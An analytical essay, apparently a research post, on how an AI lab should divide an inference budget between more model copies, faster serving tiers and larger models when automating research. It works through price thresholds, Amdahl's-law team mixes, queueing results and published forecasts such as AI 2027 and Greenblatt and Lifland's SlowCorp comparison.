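### When does a larger model pay?

The model decision has a matching rule. A better model wins if

k > c^λ, or λ < ln k / ln c

The table shows how much the more expensive model must speed up research to be worth its price, assuming both models use the same number of tokens per cycle.

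| Better and cheaper model | Price ratio (c) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both in fast mode | 2 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 4 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 4.0 times | 15.8 times | 100 times |

Nobody has measured k for Astra over Sol. If Astra made research 1.5 times as fast, it would be worth its price when λ is below 0.29. That limit would rise to 0.57 if Astra made research 2.2 times as fast, and to 1 at 4 times. The payoff is likely to differ between fields. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that it depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

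This rule does not include the time spent waiting for experiments. Running a model faster can only shorten the thinking part of a cycle, whereas a better model can choose a more useful experiment and so get more from the whole cycle. The longer experiments take, the greater the advantage of a better model over a faster one.

Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for both Claude Opus 5.5 in fast mode and the larger Fable 5.2 in standard mode, so buyers can choose between a faster model and a larger one at the same price. If both models have the same standard speed and use the same number of tokens per cycle, Fable is the better purchase when k is greater than g^(1−λ). With a λ of 0.6, Fable has to make research 1.44 times as fast as Opus does if there is no waiting, but only 1.15 times as fast if waiting takes up half the cycle. With a λ of 0.3, the figures are 1.90 and 1.28.

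If a lab could choose any model size, it should move to larger models until using another 1% of compute per token raises the pace of research by only λ percent. A dense model trained with ten times the compute takes about 3.2 times as much compute per token to run. To be worth using at the same serial speed, it has to make research 1.4 times as fast when λ is 0.3, or twice as fast when λ is 0.6. Davidson's two estimates of the speedup from such a model, 2.2 and 4, both exceed these thresholds. If every step up in size helped as much as this one, the best choice would again be a corner solution, with the lab using the most capable model available.

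The answer is less clear if the lab runs both models at their top speeds. By the square-root rule, the larger model is then only 56% as fast, and with no waiting it has to satisfy

k > c^λ × (1/0.56)^(1−λ)

That raises the requirement to 2.1 times for a λ of 0.3 and 2.5 times for a λ of 0.6. Davidson's lower estimate barely meets the 2.1 requirement and falls short of 2.5, so a lab that wants very fast copies has reason to prefer a smaller model.

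### How the best split changes with the assumptions

λ may not be constant, so the table lists the best use of the budget under several assumptions about how research responds to extra copies. The row on independent attempts uses a published formula, and the row on work in stages uses a published model of computer chips. The other rows are original calculations at current prices.

| Assumption about research | Speed and number of copies | Model |
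|---|---|---|
| Every copy adds as much as the last (λ = 1) | As many standard copies as possible | The one with the most research per dollar |
| λ = 0.6, no waiting | Close to a tie between standard and fast tiers | Astra if it makes research more than 2.3 times as fast as Sol does |
| λ = 0.3, no waiting | A few very fast copies | Astra if it makes research more than 1.5 times as fast |
| λ = 0.6, half the cycle waiting | Standard copies | Astra, on the same condition as with no waiting |
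| A ceiling on useful copies | Enough copies to reach the ceiling, with the rest of the money spent on speed | A better one if money is left over |
| Experiment chips always busy | Enough copies to keep the chips busy | The best one, with more thinking per experiment |
| A step that weak models can't do | Whatever remains affordable | The cheapest one that can do the step |
| Independent attempts, of which only the best counts | Many standard copies or small teams | Astra if its average score is about 0.45 standard deviations higher |
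| Some stages that only one copy can work on | One very fast copy for those stages and many standard copies for the rest | A strong lead with cheaper helpers |

In Epoch AI's formula, doubling the copies doubles the output, so the formula belongs in the first row. In that case, it is not worth paying more than the standard price for any fast tier.

### A ceiling on useful copies

In Trammell's model, copies beyond the number that current coordination tools can handle add nothing. A lab that reaches this limit can make its existing copies faster or better. Trammell treats improved research judgment as a separate way for AI systems to speed up research, so a better model can help even at that limit.

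Suppose that only 50 copies of Astra can work usefully at once and there is no waiting. Fifty standard copies cost $360 an hour, so a lab with $1,000 has $640 left, which is enough to move 22 of them to the fast tier. If only 28 copies could work usefully, the lab could afford to run them all on the fast tier. In these cases λ no longer matters much, because the lab gives up no useful copies to pay for speed.

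The ceiling affects the choice of model in the same way. If at most 139 copies are useful, a lab that buys Sol can't use the other 417 copies its $1,000 would pay for. It should buy 139 copies of Astra instead, even if Astra is only slightly better.

### Scarce chips for experiments

The AI researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck. The exponent of 0.3 for a lab with fixed experiment compute combines a λ of 0.6 for labor with the assumption that thinking accounts for half of progress. Using 0.3 in the rule for speed is an easy mistake, and it implies that a shortage of experiments reduces the gain from extra copies but not the gain from faster ones.

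If the shortage limits both equally, progress is proportional to (g × N^0.6)^0.5. The square root doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the lab should compare the speed thresholds with 0.6, not 0.3. With no waiting, standard speed then narrowly beats Astra's fast tier instead of losing to it by a wide margin. If faster instances can partly avoid the shortage, for example by designing smaller experiments, the right exponent is between 0.3 and 0.6. For the choice of model, 0.3 still applies as long as k measures the speedup of the whole project with experiment compute held fixed.

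Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests a stricter case, in which more thinking can't replace experiments at all. Suppose the lab's chips can run 20 experiments at once, each experiment takes five hours to run, and a standard copy of Astra takes another five hours to plan it. Forty copies keep the chips busy. They start four experiments an hour, each needing $36 of thinking, so the thinking costs $144 an hour.

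The remaining $856 can't buy any more experiments, but it could pay for nearly seven times as much thinking about each one, or for a better model if there is one. The lab could also move everything to Ultrafast, which would cost $432 an hour until the end of February and $864 afterwards. The number of experiments would stay the same, but the lab would need only 23 copies to keep the chips busy, and fewer plans would be out of date by the time it ran them. When experiments are this scarce, the lab may be able to afford the premium for speed simply because it has no better use for the inference budget.

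### A step that weaker models can't do

If Sol can't do an essential step, its share of the budget produces nothing until Astra has done that step. The lab has to buy access to a model that can do the step before the number of copies matters.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for such thresholds using very large token budgets. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five long runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis. The gains were significantly concentrated on the harder tasks in three of the benchmarks, which covered cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line work. Token use improved less consistently. The older models had up to 50 million tokens per run on the cybersecurity tasks, so many of their failures were probably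 not due to a lack of thinking time. But five runs are too few to rule out that a model would solve a task if given a hundred.

### Independent attempts

When the lab keeps only the best of many separate attempts, each extra copy adds less than the one before. Wang and colleagues compare two workers whose scores are normally distributed with the same spread, where one uses ten times as much compute per attempt as the other. If the budget covers 200 attempts by the worker that uses less compute, the other is worth using when its average score is at least 0.88 standard deviations higher.

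Applying the same formula to a choice between 556 attempts by Sol and 139 by Astra gives a threshold of about 0.45 standard deviations. The threshold is low for a model that costs four times as much because few of Sol's last 417 attempts beat the best of its first 139.

Wang and colleagues also compared teams of ten copies of a 27-billion-parameter model with single copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A team cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. With a budget equal to the price of five Sol agents, the teams scored higher than Sol on four of eight tasks and lower on the other four. Sol's average scores were high, but its scores varied so little between runs that additional runs hardly raised its best score. The threshold assumes that both models' scores have the same spread, which may be wrong for a very reliable model, and repeated attempts with such a model are less useful.

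Speed is a poor use of the budget on these tasks if a faster copy only does more work in the same session. On the Graph Node Classification task, doubling the session length raised the average score by 0.7 points, but it would have had to raise it by 3.4 points to justify the extra budget.

### Mixed speeds and mixed models

So far, each option has used one speed and one model for most of the work. Computer designers faced a similar problem when they began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. In *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2007) asked whether a chip of fixed size should have many small cores, a few large ones, or one large core and many small ones. They divided a program into a part that runs perfectly in parallel and a part that only one core can work on. They assumed that a core's speed grows with the square root of its size, so a core six times as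 fast takes 36 times the space.

OpenAI's prices from March happen to match this rule. An Ultrafast copy of GPT-6.2 Astra should write six times as many tokens per hour as a standard copy, at six times the price per token, so it costs 36 times as much per hour. The next table shows how much faster a budget of $1,000 an hour would finish a project than one standard copy would, based on Hill and Marty's formulas and ignoring experiments.

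| How the lab spends $1,000 an hour | 50% of the work is parallel | 90% is parallel | 99% is parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 standard copies | 2.0 times | 9.4 times | 58 times |
| 28 fast copies | 4.8 times | 19 times | 55 times |
| 4 Ultrafast copies | 9.5 times | 18 times | 23 times |
| 1 Ultrafast copy and 103 standard ones | 11.4 times | 40 times | 93 times |
| 1 Ultrafast copy or 139 standard ones, switching as needed | 11.5 times | 43 times | 114 times |

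The mixed team outperforms every uniform team, often by a factor of two or more. The fast copy is inefficient by itself, since it uses 36 times as much compute to run six times as fast, but it shortens the stages when the other copies would be idle. Hill and Marty found the same for chips. For a program that is 97.5% parallel, the best mixed chip with space for 256 small cores is 125 times as fast as one small core, while the best uniform chip of the same size is 51 times as fast.

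The last row corresponds to what they call a dynamic chip, which combines its cores for the serial parts of a program and separates them for the rest. Building such a chip was a difficult engineering problem in 2007, but a lab that pays by the token can do something similar by starting an Ultrafast copy only when it needs one. Switching can add a little work, since the fast copy may have to read the project's context again.

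The gains in practice would be smaller, because no project divides this cleanly. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams whose members received their shares of the work in advance. The teams gained almost nothing on highly serial tasks, and even on highly parallel ones their speedup was well below the limit given by Amdahl's law.

A lab can also mix models. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) studies where spending another dollar raises the score most. A lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to reproduce a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it couldn't see. It could delegate planning, coding, testing or all three to other agents.

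Delegating only the planning, including finding out how the program behaved, gained 3.8 points for each additional $100, while no other arrangement gained more than 2.4 points. When Luna, a much cheaper model, did the planning, the team achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the added cost, or 3.4 times as much improvement per dollar. But when Luna agents wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more.

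The best number of helpers also depended on their job. Adding planners kept raising the score, but adding coders and testers stopped helping beyond about four. A mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team of five and cost 70% less.

In Liu's experiment with a strong manager, weak workers wrote the code successfully, but they were fixing single bugs rather than building whole programs. Both experiments used cheap models to gather information and a strong one to decide what to do with it. The best stage to delegate varies by task. Samway and colleagues found that delegating the coding helped most on a benchmark that supplied the structure of each program. They changed one choice at a time, so they may have missed a better combination.

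### Published answers to similar problems

For AI research itself, the closest published solution comes from Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*. Their agents entered past machine-learning competitions, with one chip each and a shared database of solutions, and the score was their percentile rank among human entrants. The team fitted a formula for the score of N agents after t hours:

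score = 100 × G / (G + 1)

G = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

For a fixed budget of C chip-hours, the best number of agents is about 0.74 × √C. Doubling the budget means running about 1.4 times as many agents, each for about 1.4 times as long. With 192 chip-hours (eight chips for a day), the formula gives ten agents running for 19 hours. The best split balances the number of agents against running time because increasing either has diminishing returns.

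This fit is based on agents that used Gemini 3.0 Pro. With the constants that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best use of the same 192 chip-hours would be to run four agents for 48 hours.

Their formula also implies a value for λ, based on how much less time a larger team needs to reach the same score. With eight agents after 24 hours, λ is about 1.1 for the older model and 0.7 for the newer one. Both values exceed every threshold for buying speed. But each additional agent came with its own chip for experiments, which an inference budget wouldn't pay for. The gain also depended on the agents sharing their work, since eight that worked separately ended at about the same level as one agent with one chip.

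McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens raised the average from 42% to 61% on a set of expert questions, but only from 67% to 70% on software problems and from 63% to 65% on research mathematics. On the software problems, ten runs overtook one only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens.

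Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, as in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' formula. On the mathematics problems, three of the newer models did better with one long run, although there were only 12 problems. As models get better at long tasks, the best split may therefore move towards fewer copies that each do more. But both studies compared more copies with a longer run at the same price per token, so they don't show whether a faster run is worth a higher price.

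*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) shows in theory that the best split can be an extreme one, using yes-or-no questions that agents answer slightly better than chance and decide by majority vote. Suppose an agent's advantage over chance grows as its compute to the power β, and a group's advantage grows as its size to the power e. Dividing a fixed budget among N agents then multiplies the advantage by N^(e−β), compared with giving the whole budget to one agent. Many agents do better if e is greater than β, and one agent with all the compute does better otherwise, until the gain from adding agents or from adding compute per agent reaches its limit.

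Even in good conditions, e is fairly low. When three independent agents vote, a small advantage over chance grows by half, so repeated rounds of voting give an e of ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 0.37. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, e falls to 0.31, and it falls further if their messages lose information. Research involves much more than voting, but voting is a good model of copies judging whether an idea is promising.

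Queueing theory has an older version of the choice between copies and speed. *How many servers are best in a dual-priority system?* (2006) compares one fast server with several slow ones that have the same total capacity, when some jobs have priority over others. Several slow servers often give a shorter average response time, partly because a long job on a single server can hold up everything behind it. The result depends on the load and on how much the jobs vary in length. The comparison assumes that speed costs nothing extra, but an AI lab has to pay more for it. This makes the case for several standard copies stronger than the case for several slow servers when the work is a stream of separate jobs of very different lengths.

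## What have forecasts assumed about copies and speed?

Anyone who forecasts the automation of AI research has to guess how many AI researchers a company will run and how fast they will work. Most of the guesses below date from 2025, before OpenAI sold a leading model at hundreds of tokens per second.

### The workforce in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. Together they do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times.

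Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the scenario, expected a leading company to have the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in 2027 and to use 5% of them for running AI researchers. They estimated that this would be enough for 200,000 copies, each running at about 400 tokens per second on the equivalent of 2.5 H100s.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the tradeoff between copies and speed for the same scenario. It assumed a model with 10 trillion parameters and a future inference chip with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, with a full model on every chip. If each model were spread over ten chips and served only ten requests at a time, the same hardware could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the chips would produce about one-fifteenth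 as many tokens per second in total.

The fast end of this range is probably too optimistic, because Dean assumed that communication between chips takes no extra time. His model has 250 layers, so if it combines partial results four times per layer, it needs 1,000 exchanges per token. At 1,350 tokens per second, each exchange would have to take less than 0.74 microseconds, but Erdil allows about one microsecond just for a message between neighbouring chips. By Erdil's formula, the model could generate at most about 270 tokens per second on these chips without speculative decoding.

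Dean guessed that OpenBrain would value copies and speed about equally. He forecast that it would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year, as the average model shrinks to 2 trillion parameters. His summary instead gives a million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of the year. The scenario has 400,000 copies of its last model in November, according to a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*.

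All these copies use about 6% of the company's computing power. Dean kept the share low because a larger workforce would run short of chips for experiments. Experiments get 35% of the computing power by the end of 2027.

### How fast is "human speed"?

Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, so he assumes a person thinks at ten words per second. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 13 tokens per second. Thirty times human speed is then 400 tokens per second, and 50 times is about 670.

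Other forecasters use "speed" to mean something broader. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "30 times" means that a task takes a thirtieth of the time, however fast the AI writes. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of effective compute, starts from 50 times human speed and breaks it down as follows:

| Source of the speedup | Factor |
|---|---|
| Working at all hours without getting tired | 3 |
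| Thinking faster | 5 |
| Coordinating better | 2 |
| Varying the compute per task, or handing over to a cheaper and faster model | 2 |

The factors multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50. Only the factor of 5 is direct speed. If a person works at 13 tokens per second, a model five times as fast would generate about 67 tokens per second, not much more than the 54 that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra at standard speed. Two forecasts that both assume "50 times human speed" can therefore differ tenfold in the generation speed they require.

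Greenblatt also used 50 times human speed in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, where he and Lifland imagine a company with 200,000 AI researchers working at that speed. The table compares this workforce with the others.

| Forecast | AI workers | Speed relative to a person | Workers × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 50,000 | 30 | 1.5 million |
| Dean, average for 2027 | 300,000 | about 20 | 6 million |
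| Greenblatt and Lifland | 200,000 | 50 | 10 million |
| Redwood Research | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million |
| Forethought | 30,000 | 30 | 900,000 |

Greenblatt and Lifland say their numbers are basically those of AI 2027, but their workforce does nearly seven times as much work as Kokotajlo and Lifland's. One reason is that Kokotajlo and Lifland count four copies as one worker. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that a fifth of an H100 can do one person's thinking, so their workforce would need 2 million H100s, four times as many as Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

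### From a workforce to a pace of research

Davidson and Houlden assume Forethought's figure rather than deriving it from hardware. They use the same scenario as Forethought's interviews, with 30 AI copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast.

Their formula gives more weight to speed than to copies. Thirty times as many copies make software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast, while thirty times the speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast, because speed avoids the losses from parallel work. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. The same 900-fold increase in labor would make it 7.7 times as fast if it came only from extra copies, and 30 times as fast if it came only from speed.

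Kokotajlo and Lifland reached similar numbers by a different method. In informal polls, AI researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of the compute. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, and Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that the company would progress 7 times as fast. They guessed that having 30 times as many workers would multiply progress by another 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. These factors correspond to exponents of 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for copies, close to Forethought's 0.5 and 0.3. After multiplying by 2.5 for better researchers and applying a penalty for their lack of diversity, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast research at 25 times the normal pace.

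One forecast is that AI systems superhuman only at coding would speed up research by a factor of 5. Coding would go about 100 times as fast, but people would still choose the experiments, and the experiments would still take time. Part of the gain comes from lending all the company's chips to one team. Today, a team that went from 20% of the chips to all of them might progress only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With fast AI coders, it could progress about 5 times as fast.

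Forethought supplements its formula with simulations. These draw the initial speedup from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easy improvements.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, forecasts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the earlier model did. It represents AI coding labor as computing power multiplied by an efficiency that grows as models improve, without specifying a number of copies or a speed in tokens per second. It combines this with human labor and raises the total to a power of about 0.5 to allow for losses from parallel work, so a hundred times as much coding labor is equivalent to about ten times as much serial labor. Experiments also limit the gain, and the forecasters are very unsure how much. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from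 unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times.

The model treats research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, separately. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so neither limit applies to it. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, which is a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation. Lifland's parameters give a 38% chance that taste alone improves fast enough to keep progress accelerating until it nears physical limits.

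METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calculates labor from the share of research that AI has automated, without modeling the AI workforce. If that share is f, the model divides human labor by 1 − f, so 99% automation multiplies labor by 100, regardless of the mix of copies and speed.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

People find it hard to judge how much 200,000 very fast researchers would achieve. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore ask how much a present-day company would lose if it had fewer, slower researchers. They compare three imaginary companies.

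| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

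NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers that think 50 times as fast, so they experience 50 years in each calendar year. Each chip does less computing per year of their thought, and the number of chips is reduced in proportion to reflect this.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, with the same 50-fold change in time and a larger change in staff. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do badly should therefore expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times as fast.

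This argument works only if a speedup helps about as much as an equal slowdown hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland defend this assumption by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. For the aliens, working at human speed would be as big a change as AutomatedCorp is for us. Unless human thinking speed is special, the gains should be similar.

Forethought's exponents give nearly the same numbers. SlowCorp would be about 11 times slower than NormalCorp (50^0.5 × 5^0.3), and AutomatedCorp would be about 23 times faster (50^0.5 × 50^0.3), before counting the better researchers. This agreement doesn't confirm the symmetry, because the symmetry is built into any formula with constant exponents.

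The main objection is that companies have adapted to their current ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and ordinary training runs take longer than the one week it has. One commenter argued that it would fail largely because today's methods don't suit it. If AI had always developed under SlowCorp's conditions, training runs would use far more chips at once and finish in a day, and software would do much of the routine tuning. The commenter thought this adapted SlowCorp was the right comparison, but found it too unfamiliar to have any intuition about.

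Greenblatt and Lifland had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that computing power for AI research has grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012, so today's ratio can't be a narrow optimum. The commenter answered that this growth was gradual, which gave the field time to adapt. Another comment, on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, objected that research is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that this number didn't grow.

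I think the first objection weakens the estimate for SlowCorp more than the one for AutomatedCorp, because SlowCorp has only a week to change its methods and AutomatedCorp has decades of thinking time. But if SlowCorp would do badly only because it can't adapt in a week, its failure is weak evidence about what faster researchers would gain. The second objection is more serious, because research may need a fixed number of large experiments and AutomatedCorp can run no more of them than NormalCorp.

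### What a million-fold gain would buy

AI researchers that improve algorithms can make the next generation better or faster, or let it run on less compute. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a million-fold in the first year after full automation. For each tenfold gain, he expects 3 times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more capable. A million-fold gain is six such steps, so the number of copies grows roughly 1,000-fold (3^6) and speed roughly 4-fold (1.25^6). His 20,000 AI workers at 50 times human speed would become 20 million at 200 times human speed, about 7 standard deviations more capable. Forethought applies the same split to its own assumed AI workforce and gets 30 million AI researchers at 120 times human speed.

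Greenblatt doesn't claim that this split is the best one. He includes extra copies partly because some work divides easily and gains little from greater intelligence.

The capability gain looks too large for the effective compute left after copies and speed. If copies and speed use effective compute in proportion, they take up a factor of 1,000 × 4 = 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 out of the million for capability. If each token also takes four times as much compute at four times the speed, only about 60 is left. A 250-fold gain equals 2.4 tenfold gains, which at 1.2 standard deviations each add 2.9 standard deviations instead of 7.2. To reach 7.2, each tenfold gain used for capability would have to add 3 standard deviations, and Greenblatt's evidence from language models suggests about one.

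Even assuming that the compute needed to run a model falls in proportion to the compute needed to train it may be too optimistic. Forethought estimates that making training 4 times as efficient reduces the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of 2 to 4. At the low end of that range, running 1,000 times as many copies would use up the entire million-fold gain. Other improvements, such as distillation and better caching, could reduce the compute needed per copy without using any of that gain. Greenblatt calls his analysis speculative, and if this accounting is right, he may have counted some of the gain twice.

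### Are these speeds on sale today?

OpenAI advertises 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode, which is 56 times human speed by Dean's measure. GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast tier should reach a little over 300, or about 24 times human speed. The fastest products already exceed the 230 tokens per second that Dean expected in early 2027, and Sol also exceeds Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 400. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected specialized chips to run a smaller group of copies at up to 2,000 tokens per second, which neither model approaches.

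AI 2027 is further from today's services on cost than on speed. At $2 an hour per H100, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 500,000 chips would cost $1 million an hour and generate 288 billion tokens in that time, or about $3.50 per million tokens. From March, OpenAI will charge $240 for a million Ultrafast output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly 70 times as much. The gap in cost must be smaller than the gap in price, but a company that wants to run its whole AI workforce at these speeds can't yet assume costs as low as AI 2027's.

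If every token took ten times as much compute as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, the same chips would run 20,000 copies instead of 200,000. With an exponent of 0.3 for copies, research would go half as fast. Their forecast date for a superhuman coder would also be later, because their definition requires that a company be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each 30 times as fast, on 5% of its compute. The AI Futures Model's definition of an automated coder also includes efficiency, so needing more compute per token would delay that milestone too. After that milestone, the model's forecast depends most on how quickly research taste improves.

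A high price for speed alone would matter less, because a company could run slower copies instead. At OpenAI's March prices, one Ultrafast copy of GPT-6.2 Astra costs as much as 36 standard copies, each running at a sixth of the speed. Under Forethought's exponents, the standard copies would be about 20% ahead (36^0.3 / 6^0.5 = 1.2). Greenblatt's forecasts depend even less on the price of fast tokens, because most of his 50-fold speedup comes from longer hours, better coordination and using cheaper models. The price of ordinary copies matters more to his forecasts, especially to the thought experiment with 200,000 copies.

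The overall pattern in Forethought's simulations would change least. A smaller initial speedup makes the whole period of rapid progress last longer, but whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. METR's model doesn't include the cost of copies or speed, so a change in either cost would affect it only by changing how much research AI automates.
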